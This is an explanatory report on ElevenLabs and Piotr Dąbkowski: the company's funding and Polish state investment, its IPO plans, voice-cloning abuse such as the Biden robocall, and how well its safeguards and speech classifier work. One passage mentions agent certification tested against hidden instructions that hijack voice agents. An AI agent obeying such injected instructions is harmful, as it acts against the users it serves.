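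The 55% from large organisations includes narration, dubbing and direct access to the speech models as well as voice agents. ElevenLabs gives growth rates for its agents product but no dollar amount. Nvidia, Salesforce, Santander, KPN and Deutsche Telekom are both customers and shareholders. They may have invested because of what they learned as customers, but their investment also means that some of the revenue behind the valuation comes from companies that gain when it rises.

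Dąbkowski has said little about this growth. His public comments on the funding are short statements in announcements, mainly about research. In June 2023, he said the company had started in April 2022, praised the team and described the goal as "completely breaking down language barriers with technology". In January 2024, he said the new money would help ElevenLabs take on bigger challenges and keep its lead in research and products, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI-generated speech startup ElevenLabs raises $80M in fresh funding* (2024). In February 2026, he spoke of building models for all kinds of audio, including music and transcription. In the same announcement, Staniszewski discussed voice agents, creative tools and a stock market listing.

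Dąbkowski's title of chief technology officer comes from ElevenLabs itself, which used it in June 2023 and January 2025. In its February 2026 announcement, the company called him only "Co-Founder".

### The Polish state's investment

In June 2026, Vinci, a fund of Poland's state development bank BGK, announced that it had invested $11 million, or just over 40 million zloty, in an extension of ElevenLabs' Series D. Rzeczpospolita's *Polski kapitał wchodzi do ElevenLabs. Nad Wisłą powstanie globalne centrum AI* (2026) describes Vinci as the company's first Polish institutional investor. Polish individuals had backed the company from the beginning, some through a group that the investor Bartek Pucek organised.

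Vinci bought about 0.1% of the company. Finance minister Andrzej Domański presented the investment as a signal that the state wanted to support Polish companies, and said the size of the stake was not the point. If Vinci paid the Series D price, the September tender offer doubled the value of its shares on paper within about three months.

ElevenLabs said it would spend the money on an AI centre in Poland. It plans to set up AI Lab Poland with BGK to keep talented people in the country. The lab would look for promising Polish start-ups and help them expand abroad, help young people move from university to internships and then permanent jobs, and hold events where researchers can meet investors.

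Rzeczpospolita reports an estimate that the lab could lead others to invest up to half a billion zloty over several years, more than twelve times what Vinci put in. Staniszewski spoke for ElevenLabs about the lab, and Dąbkowski has no known role in it. His research team could benefit, since ElevenLabs announced a research and development centre in Warsaw in January 2025 and would be well placed to hire people the lab trains.

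### Dąbkowski's stake and a possible listing

Dąbkowski's shareholding is not public. If he and Staniszewski each started with half the company, the new shares from the five funding rounds would have cut his stake to roughly 27%. Share grants to staff or any sales of his own would have reduced it further.

A stock market listing would probably reveal how much of ElevenLabs its founders own. Staniszewski said in February 2026 that the company was building towards one, and in September it hired Ethan Tandowsky as chief financial officer. Tandowsky had held the same job at the Dutch payments company Adyen and had earlier helped take it public.

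The timing of the IPO is still uncertain. The Information's *ElevenLabs Hires CFO, Eyes 2028 IPO* gives 2028 as a possible year. Staniszewski said in September that he wanted the company to be ready in two to two and a half years, or between late 2028 and early 2029. He has also said that ElevenLabs could start preparing in 2028, which would make a listing in 2029 or later more likely.

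## What has Dąbkowski said about the misuse of voice cloning, and have the safeguards worked?

Dąbkowski's fullest known statement on misuse is a few lines in TIME's September 2024 profile of him for its list of the most influential people in AI. He said ElevenLabs can "trace back every single generation" and that customers need a credit card to clone a voice, "so it's like using a gun that is connected to the internet". He also said open-source audio models, which anyone can download and run, are a larger concern. TIME only paraphrased that last remark, so his reasons are unknown.

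TIME, which has a technology agreement with ElevenLabs, rates the company's model above its competitors' but names no test. Still, it warns that some people had found ways around the safeguards, and links to a 404 Media report about the block on cloning President Biden's voice.

Searches in English and Polish found no later statement by Dąbkowski on the subject. His Polish author page on the ElevenLabs site lists a post about safety for voice agents, but the post's byline is the company's. Nearly everything else ElevenLabs has said about misuse comes from Staniszewski or a spokesperson.

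The gun comparison describes the design fairly well. ElevenLabs' models run on its own servers, so every request goes through an account that the company can inspect or close. But people can still misuse the models, and the company may only find out afterwards.

### The launch and the card requirement

The card requirement was a response to abuse. Within days of the first model's public release in late January 2023, users of the message board 4chan were using it to make celebrities appear to say vile things. Warzel (2024) describes in *ElevenLabs Is Building an Army of Voice Clones* a fake of the actor Emma Watson reading *Mein Kampf* and another of the podcaster Ben Shapiro making racist comments about a congresswoman. ElevenLabs tweeted about a "crazy weekend" and promised to crack down. It limited cloning to paid accounts, added a check on the speaker's voice and announced the speech classifier,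 a tool for judging whether a clip was made with its models.

Hany Farid, a deepfake researcher at Berkeley and co-author of one of the 2025 listening studies, told Warzel that these safeguards were "half-assed". He thought ElevenLabs had been reckless and could have released the technology in a way that was much safer but less effective for the company. All three measures came after the abuse, which supports him on timing.

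Staniszewski says in the Sequoia Capital interview that tracing, which links a generated clip to the customer account that made it, has existed from the start. If so, it was already running during the 4chan episode and didn't prevent it. He told Warzel that stopping misuse would be "a cat-and-mouse game" and that the public needed to be prepared for the technology. He also said ElevenLabs had two or three years to get ahead of larger companies, which gave it a reason to release early. Meta and OpenAI were holding back similar tools at the time.

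### Tracing and the Biden robocall

The best-documented case of tracing came a year later. Before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of residents received a call in which a clone of Biden's voice told them not to vote. The voice authentication company Pindrop compared the recording with samples from more than 120 speech generators. Pindrop was over 99% confident that the call used ElevenLabs technology, according to *Testimony of Carl Szabo* (Szabo, 2024). Siwei Lyu, a deepfake specialist at the University at Buffalo, also ran the recording through ElevenLabs' speech classifier and concluded that the company's software had probably made it.

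Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) reported by 27 January that ElevenLabs had banned the account responsible, so the company could evidently connect the clip to a customer. But the primary had taken place four days earlier, and the ban could not undo calls that had already been made.

By July 2024, ElevenLabs had still not publicly admitted that its software made the call (Wanat, 2024, *ElevenLabs’ Mati Staniszewski on tackling deepfakes, working with Disney and raising $101m*). Staniszewski wouldn't discuss particular incidents, but said people sometimes blamed the company for fakes it had nothing to do with. That same month, for example, ElevenLabs denied a claim on X that it had generated Biden's call to Kamala Harris endorsing her candidacy.

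The case also shows that the person who makes a clip may not be behind the scheme. NBC News reported that a New Orleans magician said a Democratic operative had paid him to make the recording. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. If the account belonged to the magician, tracing the clip would have identified only him.

Tracing may deter customers who expect to be pursued, but it probably does less to deter a scammer in another country who gets paid before the victim complains.

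### What a payment card proves

Requiring a payment card leaves a trail that police can follow and adds a small cost to each new account. It doesn't prove that the cardholder is the person using the account, or that the person in the recording agreed to be cloned.

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (2025) found that four of the six companies whose products it compared, including ElevenLabs, failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami reports that ElevenLabs charged the Consumer Reports researchers $5 and asked them only to tick a box confirming that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript, by contrast, made users record a specific consent statement.

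ElevenLabs did better at identifying users than at checking consent. Thomas Claburn of The Register reports that Descript, Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT let anyone open an account with a name and an email address. Consumer Reports questioned the companies in November 2024, two months after TIME published Dąbkowski's remarks, so it assessed roughly the system he had defended.

In its reply, ElevenLabs listed customer screening, voice CAPTCHA and a list of "No-Go Voices" that customers can't clone, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* (2025). The company also said it was adding signed metadata, which attaches a tamper-evident record of its origin to an audio file. This helps a newsroom that receives the original file, but not someone answering the phone, because a call transmits only the sound.

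In a voice CAPTCHA, the customer speaks set phrases within a short time so that the company can check that the voice being cloned is their own. Warzel had to complete several when he cloned his voice on a $22 account, but Consumer Reports' researchers only had to tick the box. The difference is probably because, according to Wanat's interview, the extra verification is for customers who want a high-quality voice. That leaves a serious gap, because a cheaper clone may be good enough for a short call on a poor line.

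In February 2026, ElevenLabs listed "requiring verification for voice cloning" among its safeguards, without limiting it to one kind of clone. The company may have extended the check since the comparison, but this is unclear from the wording.

### Moderation and blocked voices

ElevenLabs also uses automated checks and human reviewers to moderate the text customers submit and the voices they use. Unlike tracing, moderation can act before any harm is done. But fraud is hard to detect from the text alone because scammers often use ordinary language. A line such as "I've been in an accident and I need money" could come from a scam or a novel.

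The No-Go list covers hundreds of public figures. Starting with politicians is sensible because clones of their voices can do wide damage, but the list doesn't stop scammers from cloning a private person's voice to deceive their parents. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Maggie Hassan describes three New Hampshire families who lost about $20,000 to callers posing as relatives in trouble. Victims said the callers had used AI to imitate their relatives' voices. The letter doesn't link that case to ElevenLabs.

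Outside tests of the blocks on politicians' voices have had discouraging results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) reports that six tools, including ElevenLabs, produced convincing election disinformation in politicians' voices in 80% of tests. That figure combines the results for all six tools, so ElevenLabs' own rate could be well above or below it.

Hassan's letter, sent to Staniszewski in April 2026, asks for the numbers that would settle much of this. She wanted to know:

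- how many users ElevenLabs had banned for scams, and how it kept them from coming back;
- how many attempts at cloning without consent it had caught before the clone existed, and how many only afterwards;
- what percentage of attempts to clone a No-Go voice it stopped in real time.

An ElevenLabs spokesperson told Axios that the company has "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including blocks on celebrity voices and automated and human review (*Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, 2026). The quoted statement gives no figures. Senator Hassan also wrote to three other companies, and Axios notes that none of the four was accused of wrongdoing. The article cites an FBI figure of $893 million in losses to AI-related scams in 2025, but this covers every kind of AI and can't be attributed to any one supplier.

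Staniszewski said in July 2024 that ElevenLabs was seeing "less and less" misuse. Without counts of attempts, blocks and successful clones, outsiders can't tell whether that reflects better safeguards, weaker detection or scammers moving elsewhere.

ElevenLabs obtained a separate certification for its voice agents, called AIUC-1, after more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, and says it was the first company to activate an insurance policy based on it, according to TechDefused's *ElevenLabs activates insurance policy covering actions of its AI voice agents*. The simulations included invented answers and hidden instructions that hijack an agent. An agent could pass all of them and still use a person's voice without their consent.

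### How reliable is the speech classifier?

Anyone can use the speech classifier for free. It analyses the first minute of an uploaded clip and returns the probability that ElevenLabs' technology generated it. It detects only the company's own output, so a low score doesn't mean that a human was speaking.

ElevenLabs' *AI speech classifier* documentation reports 99% precision and 80% recall for unmodified audio. The recall figure means that the tool catches four in five ElevenLabs clips and misses the rest. Precision is the share of flagged clips that are from ElevenLabs, which depends on what people upload.

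Suppose the company tested 500 of its own clips and 500 others. The tool would catch 400 of its own and wrongly flag about 4 of the rest, a false alarm rate of 0.8%. Now suppose the public uploads 10,000 clips, of which only 100 came from ElevenLabs:

correct flags: 100 × 0.80 = 80

false alarms: 9,900 × 0.008 ≈ 79

Only about half of the flags would be right. ElevenLabs doesn't state the mix in its test, so the example shows how far the 99% could fall but doesn't measure how the tool performs in practice.

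At launch, ElevenLabs claimed more than 99% accuracy on unmodified audio. In the balanced test above, 80% recall would mean about 90% accuracy. Either the company used a very different mix of clips for the earlier figure, or its newer voices are harder to detect.

Processing the audio also makes the classifier less accurate. Plushcap's *Introducing ElevenLabs AI Speech Classifier*, a summary of the launch post, reports over 90% accuracy for audio that has been compressed or has added echo, and lower accuracy after further processing. Phone calls compress sound, which is a problem for a tool meant to help with robocalls. The classifier gave an 84% match in the Biden case, but Pindrop had cleaned up the recording first.

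ElevenLabs' public detector has also had trouble covering new models. In August 2025, a test copy of the company's *AI Speech Classifier* page warned that the tool did not reliably classify audio from Eleven v3, which was already in public use. ElevenLabs had therefore released its most expressive model before the detector could reliably recognise its output. Farid had criticised a similar order of events in the 2023 launch. A later version of the page, which advertises v4, omits the warning but does not list the models the classifier covers.

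ElevenLabs has also helped others build detectors. According to Biometric Update, it supplied the deepfake detection company Reality Defender with more than 295 hours of synthetic speech, about a fifth of Reality Defender's training data. This is useful because banks and phone companies need detectors that work on voices from many sources.

### Are open-source models the larger concern?

The company's controls don't cover models run on other people's computers, where there is no account to trace, no card to charge and no moderator. Such models are easy to find. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), a study of a commercial detector, used eight open-source voice-cloning models to make 5,120 fake recordings. Dąbkowski was right on this point. Staniszewski made the same argument in 2024 and also mentioned commercial models from countries with looser rules.

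ElevenLabs has published no figures on harm to support the claim that open-source models are the larger concern, and some evidence from 2024 suggests otherwise. Lyu said ElevenLabs' classifier was one of the first he checked when tracing a fake because the software was so commonly used. A polished service with good voices also attracts people who would never install a model themselves.

The existence of open-source tools doesn't excuse weak consent checks, because stronger checks may still deter less skilled criminals, even if determined ones can go elsewhere. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, accepted that these tools complicate matters but told Claburn it was still worth pushing American companies to protect consumers better.

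### The UK AI Security Institute partnership

On 19 February 2026, ElevenLabs announced a three-year research partnership with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. MLex's *ElevenLabs gives UK access to models in voice AI safety research deal* (2026) reports that the institute will get access to the company's models for large-scale studies.

The AI Security Institute's *Advancing AI voice security with ElevenLabs* lists two research questions: how well people can tell AI from a human in live conversation, and how the perceived identity of the other speaker affects trust and behaviour. ElevenLabs adds that researchers will examine whether people disclose more or less when they think they are talking to a machine. Live conversation is closer to a scam call than the short recordings used in most of the earlier listening studies. But neither question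 covers whether ElevenLabs' own safeguards work.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026), published in June, says the two sides will continue and deepen the research. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and Staniszewski signed it for the company. No results from the partnership have turned up so far. The AI Security Institute published RealityTest that month, a benchmark of whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked, in text and speech, but the institute's listings don't connect the benchmark with ElevenLabs.

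### The founders and European regulation

Dąbkowski has no known public position on the EU's AI Act, but Staniszewski discussed it in the 2025 Sequoia interview. He thought the Act would not help companies move faster and said of Europe's progress, "I think it's slowing it down." He considered Europe's shortage of people who had already built large companies a bigger disadvantage than regulation. He also called European talent an "extremely positive surprise" and rejected the idea that people there lack drive.

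A year earlier he had sounded more supportive of regulation. He told Wanat that companies in some countries operate without controls, and that creating a level playing field needed "a big input from regulations and public institutions". The two positions are compatible if he wants rules against misuse that apply to every supplier and fewer general obligations on developers, but he hasn't said which parts of the Act he objects to.

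Article 50 of the EU AI Act matters most for synthetic speech. It requires companies that provide audio-generating systems to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial. Anyone who uses such a system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, though the rules are lighter for obviously artistic or satirical work. Providers of voice agents must also make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious.

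The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to comply with the marking duty, so their deadline may be later. The signed metadata that ElevenLabs described to Consumer Reports is one way to mark files, but the Act also requires marking to be robust where technically feasible.

Article 50 has no exemption for open-source systems, so it formally covers the models that worried Dąbkowski. It is much harder to enforce for those models, because a person who runs one privately can change the code.
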